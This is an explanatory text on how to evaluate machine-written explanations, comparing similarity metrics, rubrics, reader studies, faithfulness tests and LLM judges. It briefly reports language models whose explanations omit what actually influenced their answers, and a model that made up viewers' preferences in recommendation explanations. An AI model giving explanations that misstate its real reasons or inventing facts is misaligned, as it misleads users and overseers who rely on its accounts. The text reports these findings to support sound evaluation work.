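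Scialom and Hill conclude that scores agree less with human ratings when a task allows more different answers and requires more general knowledge. A question such as what an animal in a photo is known for can have several correct answers with nothing in common, and recognising them takes knowledge of the world. The two question-answering datasets fit this explanation well. But the range of possible answers can't be the only influence, because the captioning results are better than the summarisation results even though a caption writer has at least as much choice, and the two simplification datasets are more than 40 points apart.

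Some of the remaining differences come from what the raters judged. PASCAL-50S raters had 50 reference captions for an image and chose which of two new captions suited it better. REALSumm raters checked whether a summary contained pieces of content taken from a reference summary. In both cases, the human judgement depended on similarity to the references. SummEval's experts instead rated, among other things, whether a summary was factually consistent with the news article.

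SummEval's experts also rated relevance, meaning how well a summary selects the important content. BLEURT's correlation with relevance was 27.3, nearly three times its correlation with correctness on the same 1,600 summaries. A much simpler measure, which doesn't use a reference, predicted correctness better. Scialom and Hill counted the three-word sequences in a summary that do not occur in the article and divided by the summary's length. The result had a correlation of −35.2 with correctness, so summaries that copied more from the article tended to be more correct.

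The OK-VQA results also suggest that metrics may underrate unusual explanations. Annotators rated each answer's correctness and estimated how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. BLEURT had a correlation of 27.6 with this estimate and 18.4 with correctness, and ROUGE-L had 29.5 and 19.8. The gaps are uncertain with only 300 answers, but they fit the idea that metrics give low scores to correct answers that few people would think of.

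### References that are known to be false

*TruthfulQA* (2021), by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, uses BLEURT in a way that avoids one of these problems. It contains 817 questions about which many people hold false beliefs, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Each question has a list of true reference answers and a list of false ones. One of the dataset's automatic scores is

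difference = highest similarity to a true reference − highest similarity to a false reference

BLEURT, BLEU or ROUGE can measure an answer's similarity to something true and to something false. If the first score minus the second is positive, the answer is closer to something true. Subtracting also makes the metric's scale less important, because anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out.

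The method needs a false reference for the tree-root example. Suppose it is "Tree roots hold the soil in place, so planting trees leads to erosion", which is the same as candidate B.

| Candidate | BLEU-4 difference | ROUGE-L difference |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct, other focus | 0 | 0 |
| B: false | −0.239 | −0.077 |
| C: correct, reordered | +0.091 | 0 |

B now scores lowest on both metrics, whereas it came first or tied for first when the only reference was true. But A has a difference of 0, because it is equally unlike both references. Adding "Without trees, rain washes the soil away" to the true references raises A's ROUGE-L difference to 0.534. The method therefore still depends on someone having anticipated both the points and the mistakes that candidates make. A new falsehood in the words of a true reference would still get a positive difference.

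### German legal solutions

*BenGER* (May 2026) provides the strongest evidence that word overlap can follow human ratings on long explanatory texts. It used three solutions to each of 15 German exam cases, one written by a person unaided, one by a person with AI help and one by a language model. Three reviewers graded each of the 45 solutions without knowing its origin. BLEU had a Pearson correlation of 0.70 with the average grade, higher than almost any item-level figure for explanations. The cosine similarity of whole-text embeddings reached only 0.32.

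Those two figures come from different sets of texts, because the researchers had embedding similarities for only 22 of the 45 solutions. The fairest comparison uses the 15 solutions by language models, which have scores on all the metrics.

| Metric | All available solutions | Language-model solutions only |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.72 (45 texts) | 0.78 |
| BLEU | 0.70 (45 texts) | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.68 (45 texts) | 0.68 |
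| MoverScore | 0.85 (22 texts) | 0.85 |
| BERTScore | 0.59 (15 texts) | 0.59 |
| Whole-text embeddings | 0.32 (22 texts) | −0.01 |

MoverScore has the highest correlation in both columns. It also uses embeddings but compares them word by word, so the result is not evidence that matching words works better than comparing meaning. Comparing texts in detail worked better than reducing each text to a single vector. All solutions to a case are about the same dispute, so their whole-text vectors are probably similar whether or not the legal reasoning is sound. The study did not include BLEURT.

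Unlike an explanation of erosion, a German law exam solution follows a fixed procedure and leaves little freedom in wording. It names the rule to be examined, defines its conditions, applies them to the facts and states the result, in that order and for every rule. The grading rubric gives 90 of its 100 points to the parts of this procedure. The solution also cites statutes by number and uses fixed technical terms. If it lacks the reference's terms, it has often left out a step or applied the wrong statute, and it deserves to lose points.

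The reviewers used a rubric based on the model solution, so the researchers expect some correlation between any valid grader's scores and overlap with that solution. The high correlation shows that BLEU can approximate how closely a solution meets the standard set by the model solution. It is weaker evidence that BLEU would give a high score to a sound solution that takes a different approach.

Length also accounts for part of the correlation. On a larger set of 581 published exam cases, Llama 4's solutions averaged 709 words and had a BLEU of 0.004, while GPT-5.4's averaged 2,649 words and had a BLEU of 0.078. With a hypothetical 3,000-word reference, the brevity penalty alone would multiply BLEU by 0.04 for the shorter text and by 0.88 for the longer. GPT-5.4's solutions were also better, so in this case the penalty favored the better solutions. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest solutions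 and had the highest BLEU, 0.081, although an LLM judge scored them about ten points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini's solutions were little more than half as long and had a BLEU of 0.039. In the smaller set with human grades, controlling for length weakened the correlations of the word-overlap metrics but did not remove them.

The sample is also small. If the solutions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be 0.51 to 0.82 for BLEU (45 solutions) and −0.12 to 0.65 for whole-text embeddings (22 texts). The true intervals may be wider because there are three solutions to each case. Correlations are lower in the study's larger sets of texts, but those use the LLM judge's scores instead of human grades.

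| Texts scored by the LLM judge | Number | BLEU | ROUGE | Whole-text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, the 15 cases | 180 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Language models, published exam cases | 6,959 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Language models, short questions | 6,365 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| People without AI | 65 | 0.35 | 0.61 | – |
| People with AI | 155 | 0.27 | 0.37 | – |

The study has embedding similarities for only a few of the human texts. The judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the human grades, so replacing the human graders with the judge can explain only part of the drop. The judge also gave solutions with high overlap less credit than the human graders did, so a bias toward text that resembles the reference is unlikely to have produced the correlations.

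The third row is the most relevant to explanations. Each short question asks for a yes or no and a brief legal justification, which most models gave in roughly 50 to 110 words. The questions involve the same kind of law and technical terms as the exam cases, but BLEU's correlation almost disappears. A long solution contains dozens of steps, and a weak one misses many of them, which lowers its overlap with the reference. In a short answer, a single wrong step can reverse the decision while most of the words still match the reference, as happens with Candidate B.

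### When overlap tracks quality

These results suggest four conditions under which similarity to a reference can be a reasonable guide to quality.

A metric's high correlation with human ratings in translation is little reason to trust it on another task unless most good answers to a question in that task make the same points, as they do when a text has to express a given set of facts. A simple way to test this is to have two knowledgeable people answer a few of the questions separately and see whether they make the same points.

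For similarity scores to follow human ratings, standard terms must leave little choice of wording. An explanation of why a car design breaks a rule may have to name the part, the limit and the measurement, and a text without these terms is probably incomplete. An explanation for a general reader usually has more freedom and can say either "soil erodes" or "rain carries the earth away". However, fixed terms only help detect omissions, not errors such as a misplaced "never".

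For scores to follow human ratings closely, the texts must differ widely in quality. A metric may be good enough to find empty, garbled or irrelevant explanations and still be useless for choosing between two competent ones. A published correlation may therefore be a poor guide if its texts included many failures that the models in question no longer produce.

The score should be an average over many items. *BenGER* reports a correlation of only 0.37 between BERTScore and the LLM judge's scores for single solutions to the published exam cases, but a Spearman correlation of 0.97 when the twelve language models are ranked by their average scores.

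A rough calculation shows how averaging and differences in quality work together. Suppose that a metric's item-level correlation with ratings is r, that two systems differ in quality by d standard deviations, and that each has answered n questions. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped and the metric's errors are independent and favour neither system, the chance that the better system gets the higher average is the share of a standard bell curve below

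z = r × d × √(n ÷ 2)

With an item-level correlation of 0.2, the chances are as follows.

| Difference in quality | 1 question | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 53% | 76% | 99% |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 51% | 56% | 67% |

The same weak metric is close to chance at picking the better of two explanations, but almost certain to pick the better of two clearly different systems after 1,000 questions. For two similar systems, even 1,000 questions are not enough. If one system's explanations usually focus on the same things as the reference writer's, the metric's errors favour that system, and more questions can make a wrong ranking more certain.

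## Choosing a check for correctness and usefulness

Similarity scores can't settle whether an explanation is true, complete or helpful, so each of these questions needs its own check.

| Question | Check | What it takes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | Expert judgement, entailment or claim-by-claim verification | Expert time, or a source that settles the claims | One decisive false claim gets lost among many true ones |
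| Does it cover what is needed? | A rubric of required points | Someone who knows the topic and writes a list for each question | It penalises a sound explanation that takes another route |
| Does it help? | A task that readers do with and without it | Dozens or hundreds of readers | The result may hold only for those readers and that task |
| Does it describe what a model computes? | Predictions made from the explanation | Access to the model | The explanation can predict well without naming the real cause |
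| Did a system change between versions? | Similarity scores on a fixed set of items | Very little, once references exist | A higher score need not mean better explanations |

### Is the explanation true?

Experts are the best judges when the facts need interpretation, provided they have the material in front of them. But their reviews take time. At the pace of Zhou and colleagues' medical experts, one expert would need about 125 hours to review 1,000 explanations.

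An entailment check takes much less work. A classifier like the one used in BLEURT's training estimates whether a source passage implies the explanation, contradicts it or does neither. The passage should come from a textbook or another source that settles the question. If it is the reference explanation, the check comes closer to measuring similarity again. A label of "neither" doesn't mean the explanation is false. For example, a textbook passage about roots neither implies nor contradicts candidate A, "Without trees, wind and rain wash the ground away", so someone has to find a passage about rain. For a long explanation, a single label also doesn't show which sentence is at fault.

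Claim-by-claim verification fixes that last problem by splitting the explanation first. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, use a version for explanations of images. A model turns each visual claim into a question, another model answers the questions by looking at the image, and

score = questions answered "yes" ÷ all questions

For a text, the verifier can check claims against a source passage instead. Candidate B, "Tree roots hold the soil in place, so planting trees leads to erosion", makes two claims. A correct verifier would confirm the one about roots and reject the one about planting, for a score of 0.5. If B made eight more true claims, it would score 0.9 and still answer the question wrongly. Listing the rejected claims is therefore better than reporting only the share that passed. Splitting an explanation into claims can also lose the causal link between them,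 so that link needs a separate question.

*ExCritique* also includes a score for how strongly an explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the other options. To compute it, *ExCritique* hides the answer options wherever the explanation mentions them, uses an entailment model to estimate how strongly the explanation supports each option, and divides the support for the chosen answer by the total. With invented support values of 0.6 for the chosen answer and 0.2 and 0.1 for the others, the score is 0.67. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer can score just as high, because the formula doesn't account for which answer is correct.

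### Does it cover what is needed?

A rubric lists the points an explanation must contain to answer a particular question. The merged list of points from several references is a good start, once someone who knows the audience has removed the points those readers don't need. A grader then marks each point as present or absent.

If the rubric's points are worded too narrowly, they bring back the penalty for a different focus. For example, "mentions roots" would fail candidate A, while "gives at least one true reason why soil is lost without trees" accepts both roots and rain. Each point should also be a full statement rather than just a concept to mention. Hossain and colleagues automate a looser check, which lists the concepts relevant to an image and a question and counts how many the explanation mentions. In the tree-root example, if the listed concepts were "trees", "roots", "soil" and "erosion",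 this check would give full marks to candidate B, which is false.

A general rubric saves the work of writing a list for every question. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, borrowed the idea from the marking of school and university essays. Graders first write down the task, the audience and the goal, and then answer yes-or-no questions in a fixed order:

1. Does the text state a choice and a reason for it? If not, grading stops, because the explanation is incomplete.
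2. Is it grammatical, cohesive, coherent, concise and appropriate, with suitable words? A single "no" makes it a bad explanation and ends the grading.
3. Does it give evidence, and is the evidence plausible?
4. Does it also try to persuade, and if so, is its position clear?

Two expert evaluators applied the rubric to 920 explanations written by people and language models. Their agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on the separate marks. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed the agreement measure themselves, so these figures aren't comparable with kappa or alpha. The rubric was good at locating faults. Bad explanations by language models mostly failed on conciseness, often because they repeated details from the question, while those by people mostly failed on coherence.

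A general rubric is a weaker check on truth. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues deliberately kept explanations of wrong answers. On an essay-grading task, the language models chose the right grade only 48% of the time, yet the evaluators judged few explanations on any task to be bad. A general rubric can therefore replace a check of how well an explanation is made, but not a check of its facts.

### Does it help a reader?

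The direct test randomly assigns readers to see the explanation or not, then compares how well the two groups do on a question that the text doesn't answer outright. For the tree-root explanation, the question might be, "A farmer has cleared a slope. What would keep the soil there through a rainy winter?" A reader who believed candidate B might advise against planting anything, and so do worse than a reader who saw no explanation.

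If a share p₁ of readers answers correctly without the explanation and p₂ with it, the number of readers needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 150 readers per group. Detecting a rise from 50% to 80% takes about 36 per group. In *XAI-ARENA*, a study of explanation ratings, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) paid 48 people £6.50 each for 20 to 30 minutes. At that rate, two groups of 150 would cost £1,950 before any platform fees.

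Asking readers whether an explanation helped them is cheaper, but it doesn't measure whether the explanation is correct. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* reports a study in which 216 people rated explanations of film recommendations. They preferred the type for which the language model had made up the viewer's preferences, because its prompt contained nothing about the viewer's past films or how the system had chosen the recommended film.

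A test of explanations that accompany an AI system's answers should include wrong answers as well as right ones. An explanation that makes readers accept more of both is persuasive, but it may do more harm than good.

### Does it describe what a model computes?

Some explanations are about a model itself, such as why it assigned a label or what a part of it responds to. These can be checked against the model's behaviour, without a reference text.

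Li and colleagues tested feature descriptions with a second model, the simulator, which uses only the description to predict a feature's activity at each word of a passage. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activity, averaged over passages. For example, if the description is "city names" and the passage is "She left Tokyo for Paris yesterday", the simulator predicts 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. If the real activity is 0, 0, 0.9, 0, 0.7, 0, the correlation is 0.99. If the feature responds only to Tokyo, with activity of 0.9 there and 0 elsewhere, the description is too broad and the correlation falls to 0.63.

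Simulation can distinguish between descriptions that score about the same against a reference. Li and colleagues trained several models to write descriptions. An LLM judge that compared the descriptions with reference labels gave one model 77.1 out of 100 and another 76.0, which is not a significant difference. On simulation, the first model scored 42.7, significantly worse than the best model, and the second scored 45.6. Simulation also works where no reference labels exist, as with the model's complete internal state at a given word. However, the simulator can misread a good description. A description can also predict when a feature is active without identifying what the feature does in the model.

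In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used two tests of this kind on explanations of single decisions. The first adds something to the prompt that pushes the model towards an answer, then checks whether the explanation reflects that influence. On sentence pairs from e-SNLI, 95.6% of explanations by the largest Qwen2.5 model passed, but only 52.6% of those by the small Llama 3 model did. The second asks a model to change an input just enough to alter its own answer, then runs the model on the changed input to check whether the answer changes. On news articles, six uncompressed models succeeded in only 29% to 49% of cases. Both tests are narrow. For example, an explanation can pass the first by mentioning the added influence while leaving out others.

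Asking an LLM judge how faithful an explanation looks is no substitute for testing its faithfulness. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the faithfulness of explanations from SHAP and LIME, a similar method. They then removed the highest-scoring input features one after another and measured how much the prediction changed. The judge's ratings had a correlation of only −0.127 with the size of that change. The ratings had a much higher correlation, 0.749, with how little the ranking of features changed when the input changed slightly, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. Part of this higher correlation came from SHAP being both more stable and better rated than LIME.

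### Did a system change between versions?

Similarity scores remain useful for noticing that a system's output has changed. Recomputing them costs little, and the same texts with the same settings give the same score. Both versions should answer the same questions, and the comparison should use the difference in score for each item:

standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of items)

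With 400 items and a standard deviation of 0.10 (invented figures), the standard error is 0.005, so an average change of 0.02 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues compared compressed versions of language models, which store their numbers less precisely, as methods such as GPTQ and AWQ do. They used BARTScore, a metric based on the probability that the language model BART assigns to one text given the other. Its scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. People and LLM judges also rated a sample of the explanations for trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

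| Qwen2.5 version | BARTScore | People | Judge (DeepSeek-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, uncompressed | −6.56 | 3.47 | 4.93 |
| 7B, GPTQ 4-bit | −6.53 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| 7B, GPTQ 8-bit | −6.60 | 2.96 | 4.93 |
| 7B, AWQ | −6.59 | 2.98 | 5.00 |
| 32B, uncompressed | −7.68 | 3.41 | 4.86 |
| 32B, GPTQ 4-bit | −6.61 | 3.32 | 5.00 |
| 32B, GPTQ 8-bit | −7.91 | 3.51 | 4.73 |
| 32B, AWQ | −9.91 | 2.55 | 4.21 |

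The AWQ version of the 32B model stands out in every column, and the metric alone would have been enough to detect the problem. But for the 7B model, BARTScore barely changed while people's trust fell by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Some of that fall may be chance, since each version had only about 30 ratings, but an unchanged score is still poor evidence that nothing has changed for readers. A higher score needs the same caution, since the 4-bit version of the 32B model gained more than a point of BARTScore and people trusted it slightly less. Reading the 20 or so items whose scores changed most is the quickest way to find out what happened.

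### LLM judges with and without a reference

An LLM judge can carry out several of these checks, depending on what its prompt contains. If the prompt includes a reference, the judge mostly grades similarity to it. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a description, the reference label, a scale from 1 to 5 and five worked examples, and asked it whether the description was accurate. Their faulty labels showed, however, that such a judge can only check whether the description matches the reference. It can still recognise a paraphrase that BLEU would miss.

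A judge without a reference needs the material that the explanation is about. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), models saw a few labelled examples, then classified an image and explained their choice. The judge received the image, the possible labels, the explanation and a nine-criterion rubric, but not the labelled examples, so it couldn't check a claim such as "this flower has broader petals than the others". To test how much this mattered, the researchers ran a second judge with and without the examples. Its two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.83 for comprehensibility, but only 0.43 for whether every claim was true of the image.

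The following prompt applies the same idea to the tree-root question. It includes facts to check against, calls for small decisions instead of an overall grade, and omits the reference.

> Question: Why does deforestation cause erosion?
>
> Reader: a ten-year-old.
>
> Facts: Roots hold soil in place. Trees shelter the ground from wind and rain. Wind and rain carry bare soil away.
>
> Explanation: [insert one candidate]
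>
> 1. List each claim in the explanation. Mark it "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered", and name the fact that decides it.
> 2. Does the explanation say that losing trees leads to losing soil?
> 3. Does it give at least one true reason for this?
> 4. List any words the reader may not know.
>
> Ignore length and style. Do not give an overall score.

These are the answers that the rubric calls for, worked out by hand. A real judge may give others.

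| Item | A: correct, other focus | B: false | C: correct, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claims | All supported | Roots supported, planting contradicted | All supported |
| 2. Losing trees leads to losing soil | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. A true reason for this | Yes, wind and rain | No | Yes, roots |
| 4. Difficult words | None | "erosion" | "erosion" |

A and C pass and B fails, a result that none of the word-overlap metrics produced. This result depends heavily on the list of facts. If the list contained only the first fact, A's claim about wind and rain would be marked "not covered", and A would have the same problem as with a single reference. Item 4 is only a guess about the reader, which a test with ten-year-olds could confirm or correct.

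Such a prompt is worth testing on a few dozen texts with known errors, including false near-copies such as B, before it is used to grade real explanations. If the judge passes many of these texts, it is not checking correctness.

### How far judges agree with people

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues report the most detailed results in favour of judges. Three researchers scored 192 explanations using the judge's rubric, with two scoring each explanation. The table compares the judge's scores with the average of the two researchers' scores.

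| Criterion | Spearman correlation | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the main things in the image | 0.741 | 0.67 |
| Comprehensible | 0.732 | 0.28 |
| Follows the instructions | 0.729 | 0.56 |
| Separates the chosen class from the others | 0.656 | 0.87 |
| Logically coherent | 0.624 | 0.56 |
| Specific | 0.607 | 0.65 |
| Concise | 0.498 | 0.20 |
| Free of invented content | 0.376 | 0.47 |
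| Counts things correctly | 0.234 | 0.87 |

Six of the nine correlations exceed 0.60, well above most figures for BLEURT or BERTScore on explanations, but the two lowest are for the criteria closest to factual correctness. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues note that nearly all explanations scored close to 5 for being free of invented content, which lowers the correlation. That is a fair defence of the judge's average accuracy, but someone looking for false explanations needs to find the few exceptions. On this criterion, a second judge with the same information had a correlation of only 0.34 with the first.

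Other favourable figures have less evidence behind them. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues report a correlation of 0.693 between GPT-5.4's ratings and people's, but all 48 participants rated explanations from the same case, about whether a customer would leave a telephone company. Li and colleagues report 81.25% agreement between the judge and one person, who compared 100 pairs of descriptions and said which was better or that they were equally good. The judge made the same choice as the person in 64 pairs and the opposite choice in 3. The other 33 earned partial credit, about half a point each on average, which raises the total to 81.25.

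Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of three judges and their 48 participants. For ordinary explanations, the highest correlations were 0.51 for trustworthiness and 0.50 for coherence. The p-values imply that each was calculated from only 12 averages, one for each model version. With 12 points, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant, but with 16, both of these would have been significant. For the models' edited inputs, however, agreement with people was weak or negative.

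The judges also disagreed with one another. The trustworthiness ratings from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had a correlation of 0.86, but Gemma 3's ratings had correlations of only 0.01 and −0.09 with theirs. Gemma 3 hardly distinguished between the 12 versions, with average ratings all between 3.47 and 3.80. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B both gave their lowest trust rating to the AWQ version of the 32B model, and so did people.

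This suggests that judges are better at finding a clear failure than at ranking competent systems. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, in which five models interpreted remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. People and the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, put the same two models at the bottom, though in opposite order, but the judge ranked people's first choice third. With only five models, two random rankings would share their bottom two one time in ten. One of the two weak models also often stopped mid-sentence, which is an easy fault to notice.

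### Length, style and model family

Han and colleagues found that the LLM judge was too literal. A model interpreted an interviewer's words, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", as astonishment. People gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't expressed astonishment explicitly. The judge gave 5 to another interpretation that stayed on topic but said little, while people gave it 2.22. So even without a reference, an LLM judge can repeat a fault of similarity metrics by rewarding closeness to the source's wording.

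The judges in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* gave longer explanations better ratings, with a correlation of 0.506. This isn't clearly a bias, since people preferred longer explanations almost as strongly and longer texts may contain more. It is more worrying that the judges preferred texts that are hard to read, and did so more strongly than people. The correlation between ratings and a standard measure of reading ease was −0.533 for the judges and −0.307 for people. For explanations meant for children or the general public, judges with this preference would favour the wrong candidates.

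A simple test for length bias is to add a sentence that repeats a point the explanation already makes, then grade the explanation again. Any increase in the score is undeserved, because the added sentence contains no new information. This bias matters because needless length was the most common fault of the language models in *Rubrik's Cube*.

Judges may also favour texts by models from their own family. Both *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* and *Rubrik's Cube* cite earlier evidence of this, but neither measures it. As a precaution, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues let GPT-4o answer the rubric's separate questions but not give a final verdict. With judges from two families, A and B, that have each graded explanations by both, the bias can be estimated as

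own-family effect = (A's rating of A − B's rating of A) − (A's rating of B − B's rating of B)

Suppose judge A gives its own family's texts 4.2 and the other family's 3.8, while judge B gives both 3.9. Judge A scores its own family's texts 0.3 points higher than judge B does and the other family's 0.1 points lower, so the effect is 0.4 points. The result doesn't change if one judge is stricter overall or one family writes better explanations. The figure combines both judges' favouritism, and separating the two requires human ratings of the same texts. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a family that wrote none of the candidates.

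Finally, some judges give different ratings when they rate the same item again. At a low, nonzero temperature (the setting that controls randomness), 3 of the 14 judges of film recommendations repeated their ratings exactly in more than 70% of cases, but 8 did so in fewer than half, and the least consistent did so in 16%. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this inconsistency.

### What to report

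A reader can interpret a score for explanations only if the report includes the following:

1. **The metric and its version.** For BLEURT, this means the checkpoint. For BERTScore, it means the model, the layer and whether the scores are rescaled, and for BLEU, the smoothing method and the way the program splits words. For an LLM judge, give the exact model, the date, the full prompt, the temperature and the number of runs, and say whether the judge saw a reference.
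2. **The references.** Give the number per item, who or what wrote them, what instructions the writers had, and whether the score is the highest or the average over several references.
3. **The baselines.** Report the score of randomly paired explanations, of a second person's explanations and of false near-copies, all with the same settings. An LLM judge should grade the same three sets.
4. **The human validation.** State how many explanations people rated, who they were, what question they answered and how well they agreed. Give the correlation with its confidence interval, separately for correctness and usefulness, and say whether it applies to single explanations or to averages. If people rated nothing, say so.
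5. **Examples of disagreement.** Print some explanations that scored low and that people approved, and some that scored high and that people rejected. Choose them by a stated rule, such as the largest gaps plus a few at random, so that readers know they aren't hand-picked. Include the evidence behind each judgement, such as the claims that a verifier rejected. One of the nine researchers and practitioners whom Hossain and colleagues interviewed trusted a score only if it matched their own judgement, and readers can't make that comparison without seeing the texts.
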